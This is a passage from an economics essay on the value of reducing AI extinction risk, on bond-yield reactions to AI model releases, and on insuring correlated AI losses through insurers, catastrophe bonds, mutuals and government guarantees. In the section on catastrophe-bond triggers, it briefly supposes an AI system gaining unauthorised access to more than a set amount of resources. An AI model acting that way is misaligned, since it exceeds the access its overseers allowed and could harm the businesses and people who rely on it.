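Although insurance against extinction is worthless, preventing extinction is worth a great deal to people alive now. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates this value using the figure of about $10 million per life that American agencies apply to ordinary safety measures. At that figure, a person would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death and $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person, to avoid a 1% risk. For about 340 million Americans, avoiding a 1% risk would be worth $34 trillion.

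How much society should actually spend also depends on what the money can achieve. In Jones's model, people choose how much of their income to give up before a single moment of danger. The best share of income, s, satisfies

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × L.

Here δ is the remaining risk of extinction, and η is the percentage by which that risk falls when spending rises by 1%. L is the value of a person's remaining life divided by their yearly consumption. Jones's cautious values are 0.01 for η, 1% for δ and 180 for L, which give 1.8%.

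The full model starts with a 1% risk that arrives in ten years. Safety spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. With γ = 2 and no weight on future generations, Jones finds that society should spend 15.8% of GDP each year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The figure falls to 8.3% if lives are worth only $5 million, and rises to 29.5% if the model also counts one future generation the size of today's population. Across ten million random combinations of assumptions, the best amount averages 8.1%, but it is zero in a third of them, mostly because the risk is small or hard to reduce.

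These yearly figures are too high because the March 2025 version of the model includes the protection from ten years of spending but the cost of only one. By Jones's own estimate, eliminating the half of the risk that spending can remove is worth about 60% of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would cost 158% of one year's GDP and remove only two thirds of that half. If the model included all ten years of cost, the first dollar of safety spending would bring about 42 cents of benefit, so the best amount to spend against a 1% risk would be zero.

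Large spending is then justified only if the risk is larger. With Jones's other assumptions unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Those risks would justify spending 8.3% or 15.8% of GDP a year, respectively. But nobody has good evidence on how much a given amount of spending would reduce the risk, and Jones chose the values for that effect for illustration.

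### How much risk faster growth is worth

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) asks what one-time risk of extinction society should accept in return for AI's benefits. It assumes that, without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. It values a year of life today at six times a year's consumption. The answer depends heavily on γ.

| γ | AI raises growth to 10% | AI brings unlimited consumption | AI raises growth to 10% and halves the death rate |
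|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If γ is above 1, there is a limit to how much consumption can improve a person's life. With γ = 2, and death counted as zero, a year at today's consumption is worth 6 units of well-being and a year of unlimited consumption is worth 7. Unlimited consumption would add 1 unit and extinction would take away 6, although both affect bond prices in the same way. Because people would get richer even without AI, the highest extinction risk worth accepting for unlimited consumption is only 1 in 14.

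Longer lives have no such limit. Halving the death rate would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and people might accept a much larger risk in exchange. Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people. He notes that many people see extinction as worse than that, which would lower all these figures.

### Interest rates as a forecast

Real interest rates, which are rates after inflation, might show how seriously investors take these possibilities. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. Ignoring uncertainty, the real rate is roughly

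impatience + γ × expected growth + yearly chance of extinction.

With γ = 2, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 5% adds about 6 percentage points to the rate, while a 1% yearly chance of extinction adds about 1 point.

In an online post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or markets were badly wrong about it. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) develops their argument, defining transformative AI as technology that either raises world growth above 30% a year or causes extinction. They found that higher real rates on inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. The bond records begin between 1985 and 1999, so they contain very few separate 20-year periods.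 Survey forecasts of inflation in 89 countries gave similar results.

Share prices are harder to interpret. Faster growth may raise companies' future profits, but higher interest rates reduce what those profits are worth today, and extinction would end them.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that economic growth can take different forms. If growth brings new kinds of goods, for example, an extra dollar may remain valuable to people who are already rich, so they would still want to save. According to Andrews and Farboodi, the June 2026 version of Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's paper acknowledges several such models, in which faster growth need not raise real rates. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026), Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations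 had not shown up in interest rates.

### Bond yields around model releases

The level of interest rates depends on many things besides AI, so Andrews and Farboodi looked at how yields changed when news about AI arrived. The July 2026 version of their paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If investors expected those models to bring faster growth or a greater risk of extinction, yields on long-term US government bonds should have risen.

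Bond yields fell by an average of more than 10 basis points (0.1 percentage points) at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks after a model release. For a bond that makes a single payment in ten years, a 10-basis-point fall raises the price by about 1%. Yields on inflation-linked bonds also fell. Most of the movement began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, possibly because some outsiders had already seen the models. The research group METR, for instance, had access to GPT-4.5 a week early.

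Andrews and Farboodi used Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, to separate good news about AI progress from bad. The median forecast date for the arrival of general AI moved earlier at the time of 17 of the releases and later at the time of the other 13. The fall in yields was concentrated around the 17.

Bond yields move for many reasons, so the authors checked whether chance could explain the pattern. In one test, they replaced the release dates with random dates from the same years, 5,000 times. In another, they kept the dates but shifted the yield record by up to 199 trading days in either direction. The table gives the probability of a result at least as extreme if releases had no effect, corrected for the number of bonds tested.

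| Releases | Random dates, 15 days either side | Shifted yields, 15 days either side | Random dates, 30 days either side | Shifted yields, 30 days either side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.080 | 0.132 | 0.150 |
| 17 faster-progress | 0.007 | 0.030 | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| 13 slower-progress | 0.976 | 1.000 | 0.744 | 1.000 |

The evidence for an effect is fairly strong in the 15-day window around the faster-progress releases, but the evidence that it lasted six weeks is weaker. A third test found that yields fell more when the Metaculus date moved closer by a larger amount. That relationship was also clear over 15 days but absent over 30.

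The pattern does not depend on one or two unusual events, such as the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank four days before the release of GPT-4. Yields still fell around the faster-progress releases when the authors dropped any three dates, although the result was no longer statistically significant for some sets of dropped dates. The pattern also held at longer maturities when they controlled for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news, and when they drew the random dates from Federal Reserve meetings, technology conferences or government bond auctions.

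### What the falls could mean

In a simple model of the period more than ten years ahead, with γ = 2, the average release would have lowered expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points, or else lowered the yearly chance of doom or bliss by 0.098 percentage points. Changes in uncertainty about growth explain almost none of the fall in this model.

Over 30 releases, these changes add up to 1.47 percentage points of growth or 2.93 percentage points of probability, which seems far too much. For the yearly chance of doom or bliss to fall by 2.93 points, investors must have started with a chance at least that high, or about 45% over 20 years. The totals also count many days more than once, because 30 windows of 60 trading days contain 1,800 days and the whole period had only about 800.

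Andrews and Farboodi consider several other explanations, including that AI may enrich people who own risky assets while making those who buy safe bonds poorer, much as in Chen's model of the household that cannot buy private AI shares. Caleb Maresca proposed a mechanism of this kind in 2026. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that compete for wealth because it will determine how much AI labour they control, and finds that one-year interest rates would rise to between 10% and 16%. Small changes in who gains from AI can therefore reverse the prediction for interest rates.

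Ricardo Caballero argues that AI makes wealthy people richer, and that they save a larger share of what they gain. Their extra savings push interest rates down even if everyone expects faster growth.

Howard Kung and co-authors suggest that faster growth would improve the US government's finances and make its debt safer, but the evidence is weak. The price of insurance against a US government default did not change consistently around the releases, and yields on corporate bonds fell too.

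Even a slightly greater fear of disasters that people survive could also lower yields. With γ = 4, raising the yearly chance of a lasting 30% fall in consumption by 0.03 percentage points would have about the same effect as the average release. With γ = 2, the increase would need to be about 0.09 points. The finding about uncertainty does not rule this out, because the model behind it assumes that growth follows a bell curve and so leaves out rare disasters.

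None of these explains why yields fell on good news about AI progress but did not rise on bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news was not really bad. The average forecast on a different Metaculus question, whether human-level AI would arrive before 2040, rose by 1.3 percentage points around the faster-progress releases and by 0.5 points around the others.

### Open and closed models

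All 30 releases in the main sample were closed models, whose developers keep the trained weights private. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The paper compared 23 open releases, from companies such as Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, with 24 closed ones.

Yields on 30-year government bonds fell by 13 to 18 basis points relative to their trend between 15 trading days before a closed release and 15 trading days after it. They rose by 11 to 15 basis points around open releases, but this rise was less certain than the fall, and in some checks it was hard to distinguish from the trend. The effect was close to zero when both kinds of release were analyzed together.

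This makes it harder to interpret the falls as investors' judgment of AI progress, because open and closed models use similar technology. Björkegren's larger sample also weakens the evidence from the Metaculus split, because he found no meaningful difference in it between releases that moved the forecast closer and those that moved it further away. When Andrews and Farboodi added releases from Meta and DeepSeek to their sample, the difference stayed in the same direction but became less statistically significant.

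The contrast may arise because open models let many more companies build their own AI systems, and those companies need to borrow to do it. Investors may also expect open models to bring faster growth or more existential risk, either of which would raise yields. Or the release dates may have coincided with other news, which is a danger with fewer than 50 events.

### What prices can show about disasters people survive

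Comparing the prices of two assets that pay out on the same future date removes doom and bliss from the calculation. A greater chance that money will be worthless by then lowers both prices by the same percentage, so the ratio between them depends only on what investors expect if money still matters.

Andrews and Farboodi applied this to ordinary and inflation-linked government bonds. The ratio rose around model releases, at least for payments nine or more years away, so the chance of doom or bliss cannot be the only thing that changed. But the rise could reflect lower expected inflation, so it doesn't show that investors changed their minds about disasters. It also doesn't explain why yields on inflation-linked bonds fell.

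Comparing a safe dollar with a dollar that pays only in a slump would be more useful. In the earlier slump example, the slump dollar's price was about 4.04% of the safe dollar's. If investors also saw a separate 1% chance of extinction, both prices would fall by 1% and the ratio would stay the same.

The ratio can't show how likely the slump is, because a 1% chance with a weight of about 4 gives almost the same ratio as a 4% chance with a weight of 1. But the price of a bill that arrives with the slump depends only on the combination of probability and weight, so nobody has to know γ or the probability to calculate it.

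Real markets offer only rough substitutes. The closest is probably an option that pays when a share index falls below a set level, but share prices can crash without much effect on consumption. The option also pays the same amount whether AI, a war or a banking crisis caused the fall. A regulator could use such prices to estimate how much more a loss costs when it comes during a general slump, but would need other evidence to estimate the chance that AI causes one.

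## Why insurers and catastrophe-bond investors cannot pool these losses away

An AI developer can shift the risk of a large loss away from its shareholders by buying insurance or by paying investors to take the risk through a bond. Insurers already pool losses from house fires and car crashes. Whether they can also pool AI losses depends on how often the claims arrive together.

### What correlation leaves in the pool

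Suppose an insurer sells n policies. Each claim has variance σ², and the correlation between any two claims is ρ. Correlation is covariance on a standard scale, where 0 means that two claims are unrelated and 1 means that they always rise and fall together. The variance of the total is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ², so

variance of total claims = nσ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

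Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average claim, which is what each policy costs the insurer:

variance of the average claim = σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n.

If ρ is 0, this falls towards zero as the insurer sells more policies. Otherwise it falls only to ρσ², however many customers join.

The earlier pooling example had 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of losing $50,000. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects 100 claims a year, give or take about ten. Even a correlation of 0.05 between customers' losses can make the worst years far more expensive. For example, that correlation could come from a shared failure that happens one year in a hundred and makes 23% of customers claim, while only 0.8% claim in other years. Each customer still has a 1% chance of a loss overall, but in the bad year the insurer faces about 2,300 claims and owes $116 million, compared with $5 million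 in an average year.

To be able to pay, the insurer has to hold money for the bad year in every other year too. Shavell (2014), in *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change*, supposes that keeping reserves available costs 4% of their value a year. The next table uses that figure and assumes that the insurer holds enough for a bad year plus a margin of four standard deviations. (The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is the typical distance from the average.)

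| Policies | Standard deviation of average claim, ρ = 0 | Standard deviation of average claim, ρ = 0.05 | Premium, ρ = 0 | Premium, ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $157 | $1,123 | $545 | $1,069 |
| 10,000 | $50 | $1,113 | $528 | $996 |
| 1 million | $5 | $1,112 | $521 | $966 |

The expected claim is $500 in every case. With a correlation of 0.05, customers pay nearly twice that, and most of the extra covers capital that goes unused 99 years in 100. If the insurer grows from 10,000 customers to a million, each customer saves only $30.

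Shavell compares two extreme cases, each with $1 billion of cover and $10 million of expected claims. In the first, a single event with a 1% chance would trigger every policy together, so the insurer needs the full $1 billion in reserve. Holding it costs $40 million a year, which raises the premiums to five times the expected claims. In the second, the insurer covers 40,000 cars against theft, and reserves of $12 million are almost certain to be enough. Shavell puts these premiums at about 1.25 times the expected claims, but this seems to be a slip, because adding the $480,000 cost of the reserves to the $10 million of expected claims gives 1.05 times.

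The cost of reserves is separate from the charge for losses that arrive when everyone is poorer. If the bad year in the table were unrelated to the wider economy, the insurer would only have to keep enough money on hand. But if it coincides with the 30% slump of the earlier examples, with γ = 4, each $500 of expected claims costs about $840 to bear before any charge for reserves. A larger insurer, or one with cheaper capital, would still face the extra $340.

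### What insurers sell today

Many American insurers are preparing to withdraw from AI risks. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a news report that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026. Insurers can choose whether to use an approved exclusion when a policy comes up for renewal, so these numbers don't measure how many customers have lost cover.

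Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research organisation RAND read insurers' filings for *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, published in September 2026. Hinton (2026) describes the results in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*. Some insurers exclude AI, occasionally in very broad terms. Berkley's exclusion for specialty policies would bar a claim by an executive whom investors sue for exaggerating what the company's AI can do. Others cover particular AI risks. Munich Re, for example, insures against models that underperform, invent facts or produce biased results. Most insurers' policies neither exclude AI nor explicitly cover it, so a customer might have a valid claim but would probably have to argue for it.

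RAND inferred the size of this silent group by elimination, and it has no data on how many insurers have adopted the standard exclusions that became available in January 2026. Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that a study by Trout and colleagues estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may sit in such silent policies. The company that published the study sells AI insurance, so it gains if customers doubt their existing cover. But brokers are worried too, and the chief executive of one, Marsh, told Saini (2026) that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (*Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

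Policies that explicitly cover AI are small. CSIS puts the highest limits from specialist insurers at $25–50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million in cover, although Semafor notes conflicting accounts of the figure. Either way, that is at most a fifth of the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay authors in a single copyright settlement, partly out of its own funds.

The prospectus for Anthropic's planned stock-market listing, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), came out on 26 October. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), it warns that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe AI incident. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) quotes the prospectus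 as saying that current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage". Companies list every danger they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits by disappointed investors, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely such an incident is. It is better evidence about the insurance, since Anthropic knows what cover it has been able to buy.

*Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the prospectus also discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses without limit. If one flaw harmed many customers with these indemnities, they would all claim against the developer at once. CSIS describes contracts in which AI suppliers instead cap their liability and leave the rest of the risk with the businesses that use their models. Those businesses then leave some of it with consumers.

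Insurance is a small part of the money the largest developers could use to pay for harms. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calculates that Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, more than 400 times OpenAI's reported insurance cover. A developer of this size could pay for most harms itself, and its shareholders would then bear the loss directly.

### Missing data and shared failures

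Insurers might refuse to cover AI risks because they don't know how likely losses are, or because they know that many losses could occur at once. EconoFact lists the lack of reliable data as one of two separate reasons why insurers doubt they can cover large AI losses. The distinction matters because data accumulate over time, but better data don't prevent a shared failure from causing many losses at once.

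CSIS considers missing information the more basic problem. Insurers often can't see which models a customer uses, what it uses them for or whether it has safeguards, and CSIS argues that every other obstacle becomes easier to remove once they can. The argument seems right for a law firm whose chatbot invents a precedent, since an insurer could inspect the firm's procedures, charge careless firms more and learn from a few years of claims. It is less convincing for a failure in the underlying model, because knowing the correlation ρ exactly doesn't reduce ρσ², the variance in the average loss that remains however many policies an insurer pools.

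Better information would help a little even there, because an insurer could avoid having too many customers on the same model. If claims are correlated only among businesses that use the same developer's models, dividing the customers equally among three developers cuts the average correlation from 0.05 to about 0.017. The standard deviation in the table would then level off at about $640 instead of $1,112. But the insurer can't divide the risk much further, because three developers supply the models for most deployments.

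Shavell doubts that missing data alone can explain a refusal to insure. An insurer should in principle charge the same to cover a single event with a 50% chance as one whose chance is equally likely to be 25% or 75%, since the overall probability is 50% in both cases. Insurers have sold policies on risks with almost no past data, such as harm to the actress Betty Grable's legs.

Pooling works less well when many customers share the same unknown risk. Suppose thousands of people each face a possible loss of $100, and the chance of loss is equally likely to be 25% for all of them or 75% for all of them. A premium of just over $50 would bankrupt the insurer half the time, so it needs to charge slightly more than $75. Not knowing which chance is the true one has the same effect as a correlation of 0.25 between the claims. If the risk is stable, this correlation fades quickly, because a year of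 claims reveals the true chance. But AI models change so often that last year's claims may be of little use in estimating the risk from this year's model.

The current limits don't clearly show which reason matters more. Missing data doesn't rule out all cover, since specialists sell policies for $50 million. But Berkley's broad exclusion applies to many claims with no obvious connection to one another, so it looks more like reluctance to price unfamiliar risks. Copyright disputes make the reasons even harder to separate. RAND found that 150 of the 249 generative AI lawsuits in one database concerned intellectual property or how developers had trained their models. OpenAI's shortage of cover may therefore owe more to the size of a few known lawsuits than to fear of an AI catastrophe.

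There is some direct evidence that insurers worry about correlation. In *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber risk at the insurance broker Aon, said that insurers cannot afford a mistake by an AI provider that becomes "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". CSIS emphasizes data, but it also says that one model's failure could trigger thousands of claims and compares the risk to terrorism or a pandemic. Its proposals include a government backstop for such losses.

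Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about insurability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They point out that policies that don't mention AI already cover some AI liability, and they expect explicit AI cover to grow as cyber insurance did. Cyber insurance also began with tiny amounts of cover and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. They may well be right about ordinary claims, but a full year's revenue from that market, which would cover the $5.4 billion CrowdStrike outage three times over, would cover only about half of one percent of a $3 trillion loss.

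### How a catastrophe bond pays

A catastrophe bond brings in money from outside the insurance industry. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that AI developers sell them, using the arrangement that insurers use for hurricanes and earthquakes:

1. The developer sets up a separate legal entity, which sells the bond to investors and keeps their money in safe assets.
2. Each year, the developer pays the investors a coupon, much as it would pay a premium to an insurer.
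3. If a defined disaster occurs before the bond matures, the entity releases some or all of the money to pay for the damage, and the investors lose it.
4. If no such disaster occurs, the investors get their money back at the end.

The money behind a catastrophe bond is set aside in advance, so victims can be paid even if the disaster bankrupts the developer. An ordinary insurer holds far less than the total it has promised to pay.

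Investors like catastrophe bonds because a hurricane in Florida has little effect on the profits of most companies. A pension fund that puts 1% of its money in a hurricane bond is no more likely to lose that money in a year when its shares fall. If the chance of losing everything is 2% a year, then under the simple theory investors should accept a coupon only about 2 percentage points above the return on safe assets.

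In practice, catastrophe-bond investors want much more than the expected loss. According to AI Frontiers, past catastrophe bonds have paid a coupon equal to the expected loss plus two to five times that loss, or 6–12% for a 2% expected loss. Hurricane risk is therefore cheap to cover only compared with a similar risk that moves with the stock market. Shavell calls the shortage of catastrophe cover a puzzle, since reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) and capital markets should be able to absorb most of the risk. He cites work by the economist Kenneth Froot on problems in the supply of reinsurance.

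AI Frontiers acknowledges that AI bonds would be less attractive in this respect, because an AI disaster bad enough to trigger one would probably also lower AI share prices. The methods of the earlier sections give a rough estimate of how much more investors would charge for a bond that pays out only in an economy-wide loss. With γ = 4 and a 2% chance of a payout, they would want about 3.0 points above the safe return if the disaster cut their consumption by 10%, and about 7.8 points if it cut it by 30%. A hurricane bond with the same expected loss would need to offer only 2 points.

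The other costs of catastrophe bonds would be added to this. If they were as high as for hurricane bonds, a bond tied to a 30% slump would have to pay roughly 12–18% a year. AI Frontiers estimates 10–14%, but it bases the markup on how new and poorly understood the risk is. The 10–14% range seems reasonable for a bond triggered by a moderate AI accident, but is probably too low for one triggered by a general collapse.

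AI Frontiers suggests that investors could protect themselves by also betting against technology shares. This could work for an individual fund, but whoever takes the other side of the bet loses more when AI shares fall. The hedge changes who bears the loss without reducing the total, just as trading Lucas's fruit trees can't improve a bad harvest.

### The best case for an AI bond

The proposal is more convincing for smaller disasters. In a hypothetical example from AI Frontiers, five developers each pay $10 million a year. At a coupon of 10–14%, their combined $50 million would support about $350–500 million of cover. With a 2% expected loss, the developers would pay five to seven times what they could expect to get back, but they would have money ready for a serious accident that few insurers would cover. AI Frontiers suggests the market could grow to $3–5 billion within years.

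Choosing a trigger for the bond would be difficult. A trigger that depends on a court's decision would closely match the developer's liability, but victims might wait years for payment. A trigger based on a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to more than a set amount of resources, would allow faster payment, but the event might cause little harm, or harm might occur without it. A trigger based on the whole industry's losses would avoid arguments about which company was responsible, but it would weaken each company's reason to be careful. AI Frontiers suggests combining these, for instance by setting the money aside when the event occurs and releasing it once a court confirms liability.

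The bonds could also give regulators a number they lack today, a measure of how safe investors think each developer is. Like the market prices discussed earlier, the price of a single bond can't isolate the probability of a disaster, but comparing developers is easier. Suppose two developers sell bonds with identical triggers, and investors demand 9 points above the safe return from one and 12 from the other. If their disasters would do equal damage to the economy and the other costs are in proportion, investors think the second developer is about a third more likely to cause one.

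AI Frontiers proposes tying each developer's coupon to an index of its safety practices, based on independent audits. Careful developers would pay less, which would offset some of the temptation to take more risks once investors were covering the losses. Because the coupon would reflect the auditors' opinion, the investors' opinion would show only in the bond's trading price.

If nobody bought the bonds, that might mean the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed, as AI Frontiers suggests. But investors could also stay away because the trigger was vague, they already owned too many AI shares or they didn't trust the index. Failure to sell would therefore be much weaker evidence of higher risk than a difference in price between two similar bonds that did sell.

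### Insuring correlated losses anyway

Correlated losses are sometimes insurable. Shavell's article is about legal changes, such as a fishing ban that costs all boat owners their income on the same day. He points out that many such changes affect only a small group, that they can offset one another, and that they are often unrelated to natural disasters or the state of the economy. Reinsurers and investors should therefore be able to share the resulting losses.

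Suppose there are 20 possible events of this kind, each with a 1% chance and each costing $1 billion. Twenty separate insurers would need $20 billion in reserve between them and would have to charge five times the expected loss. If the events are unrelated, one reinsurer could pool all 20, even though the claims within each event are still perfectly correlated. With only $2 billion in reserve, it would run short about once in a thousand years, and it would need to charge only 1.4 times the expected loss.

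Reinsurers' diversification across lines of business is probably the best answer to the claim that AI losses are uninsurable. It works for a fault that harms many customers of one company while the rest of the economy carries on. It fails when one event causes losses in many of those lines at once. Rosanes reports that insurers' silent exposure to AI agents is spread over cyber, directors' liability, general liability and technology policies. A reinsurer might treat these policies as diversified, then have to pay claims on all of them while its own investments were falling.

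Changes in liability law are a partial exception to Shavell's pattern, because ordinary liability insurance already covers them. When courts expand doctors' liability, for example, only the few doctors who harm a patient make a claim, so the insurer's losses stay small. RAND's account of AI includes the opposite case, a ruling that makes a common practice illegal for many companies at once.

Developers could also insure one another through a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. Each member would pay an equal share of any member's losses. If five developers each had $131 billion, a $200 billion judgment would bankrupt one of them alone, but sharing it would cost each member $40 billion. Members would have the expertise to judge one another's safety practices and a strong reason to do so, which would help with missing data. However, competitors might not want to open their systems to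 each other.

A mutual with five members is a small pool. If their losses are independent, the standard deviation of each member's cost is 45% of what it would be alone, but with a correlation of 0.5 it is still 77%. Members may also not have money available to cover losses. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed roughly $800 billion to computing power, and a disaster that frightened customers away from AI would hurt all five companies. The mutual could collect payments after the loss, like the contingent premiums in Assa and Boonen's model, but only from members that could still pay.

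Insurers usually limit their exposure by dividing cover into layers. One company might pay the first $50 million of losses, several reinsurers the next $250 million, and bondholders the amount above that up to $5 billion. Each knows the most it can lose, so it can sell cover even if it can't estimate the worst case. But losses within each policy's limit can still add up to a large total. If an insurer sells $1 million of AI cover to each of 100,000 businesses, a failure that hits them all could cost it $100 billion. If it caps its total payout for any one event at $1 billion and every business claims in full, each gets $10,000, or 1% of its claim.

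The next table shows how far each arrangement might reach. The figure for the mutual is hypothetical.

| Arrangement | Money available | Largest loss it could largely cover |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist AI policy | $25–50 million per customer | Harm to one customer or a few |
| Insurance of a very large developer | About $300 million, as reported for OpenAI | A moderate lawsuit |
| AI catastrophe bonds | $350–500 million at first, perhaps $3–5 billion later | A shared fault somewhat smaller than the CrowdStrike outage |
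| Mutual of five developers | About $650 billion if each had $131 billion to spare | Most shared faults, if the members don't fail together |

Even $5 billion of layered cover would pay only 2.5% of a $200 billion loss and less than 0.2% of a $3 trillion loss, and no policy or bond has any value against extinction. Larger limits could cover more of the financial losses and would help the people worst hit, but in an economy-wide loss the money would have to come from insurers, investors and developers whom the same event had made poorer.

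Shavell models firms that don't yet know whether their activity is harmful and will be liable if it is. When those firms are risk averse and can't insure against this liability, he finds that the best level of damages is below the harm. Cutting damages slightly below the full amount relieves firms of some risk, and the reduction in care has almost no net cost, because the last dollar spent on care prevents only about a dollar of harm. For a moderate loss, this is a weak reason to reduce damages for a developer with millions of shareholders, because they are close to risk neutral. In an economy-wide loss, the shareholders would be risk averse, but the victims would lack insurance too, so lower damages would shift more of the risk to them.

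## Whether a government can bear what markets cannot

Arrow and Lind's theorem is about governments, which can spread a loss over more people than any company can. But in an economy-wide loss, most of those people have just become poorer. Suppose American governments together collect 30% of a $30 trillion national income, or $9 trillion a year. If income falls by 30% and tax rates stay the same, they collect $6.3 trillion, a loss of $2.7 trillion in revenue before they pay any claims.

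### Taxpayers as shareholders

Governments often treat their borrowing rate as the full cost of the money they put at risk. Lucas (2012), in *Valuation of Government Policies and Projects*, points out that this implicitly assumes market risk costs taxpayers nothing.

Lucas and Phaup (2010), in *The Cost of Risk to the Government and Its Implications*, show that taxpayers bear the cost of the government's risk. A government borrows $100 at 5% and buys shares that return 20% in a boom and lose 2% in a recession. After interest, it gains $15 in the boom and loses $7 in the recession, an average gain of $4 if the two are equally likely. Taxpayers have to cover the $7 loss through higher taxes, fewer services or more debt, so they bear the same risk as shareholders who bought with borrowed money. The average gain only just compensates them if a dollar is worth about 2.1 times as much to them in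 the recession as in the boom.

Arrow and Lind suggested that the high returns on risky investments mostly compensate people for risks that a government could diversify away. If so, the government could ignore most of the market's charge for risk. Lucas and Phaup reply that in most studies of share returns since the 1970s, idiosyncratic risk explains little or none of the difference in returns between shares. Even small investors can diversify it away cheaply through a mutual fund. The market's charge is therefore mainly for systematic risk, which taxpayers can't diversify away either.

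American budget rules mostly leave out the charge for market risk. Under a 1990 law, agencies value federal loans and loan guarantees by discounting the expected payments at the rate on government bonds. Including market risk can turn an estimated saving into a cost. *Fair Value Analysis of Federal Loan Programs Provides Fairness for Taxpayers*, from the National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, compares two estimates for $1.5 trillion of federal credit in 2019. The official method showed a saving of $37.4 billion, while an estimate that included market risk showed a cost of $37.9 billion.

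### A guarantee priced two ways

Suppose a government promises to pay $100 billion of a developer's damages if they exceed what the developer's insurers cover, and each year there is a 1% chance that the government has to pay in full. The next table shows the fee that would cover the expected loss and the fee that would also compensate taxpayers for the timing of the loss, with γ = 4.

| State of the economy when the government pays | Fee at expected loss | Fee at the disaster weight | Hidden yearly subsidy |
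|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the loss | $1 billion | $1 billion | None |
| Consumption 10% lower | $1 billion | $1.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Consumption 30% lower | $1 billion | $4.0 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Consumption 50% lower | $1 billion | $13.9 billion | $12.9 billion |

If the government has to pay out during a 30% slump, a developer that pays a fee of $1 billion a year gets a guarantee worth about $4 billion. Under rules like those for federal loans, the budget would still show no cost, because the fee equals the expected payout.

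Lucas and Phaup describe a 2005 energy law that offered loan guarantees to companies developing new fuel technologies and required them to pay a fee equal to the government's estimated cost. The guarantees therefore had no budget cost, however many the government issued. Budget analysts still used market values to check whether the subsidy was large enough to make the projects viable.

The higher fee would pay taxpayers for bearing systematic risk, as a coupon pays a bond investor, but it would not make the state better at bearing it. The country would still be 30% poorer in the slump. To make the loss easier to bear, a government has to shift it to people or times that the disaster has hurt less.

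### Borrowing from later generations

A market can't share a loss with people who are not yet born, because they can't agree to a contract and nobody can sign one that binds them. A government can pass part of the loss on to them, because its debts outlast the voters who took them on. *Intergenerational Risk Sharing* (Gordon and Varian, 1985; published 1988) shows how far a government could share losses this way in a simple model.

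1. Each generation saves while young. A random shock with variance s then adds to its savings or reduces them before old age.
2. After a loss, the government takes half of it from the young and gives the money to the old. After a gain, it does the reverse.
3. Each generation now bears half of its own shock and half of the previous one. If the shocks are independent, the variance is s/4 + s/4, or s/2.
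4. If n generations share each shock, the variance for each falls to s/n, and the cost of bearing it vanishes as n grows.

A depression is a systematic risk for everyone alive, but it becomes idiosyncratic if the loss is pooled with the fortunes of future generations. In the earlier example of a 1% chance of a $3 trillion loss, the risk premiums totalled about $33 billion. If four equally large and equally rich generations shared the loss, each person would lose $7,500 instead of $30,000, and the premiums would total about $5 billion, ignoring interest. Shareholders have no way to arrange this sharing between generations.

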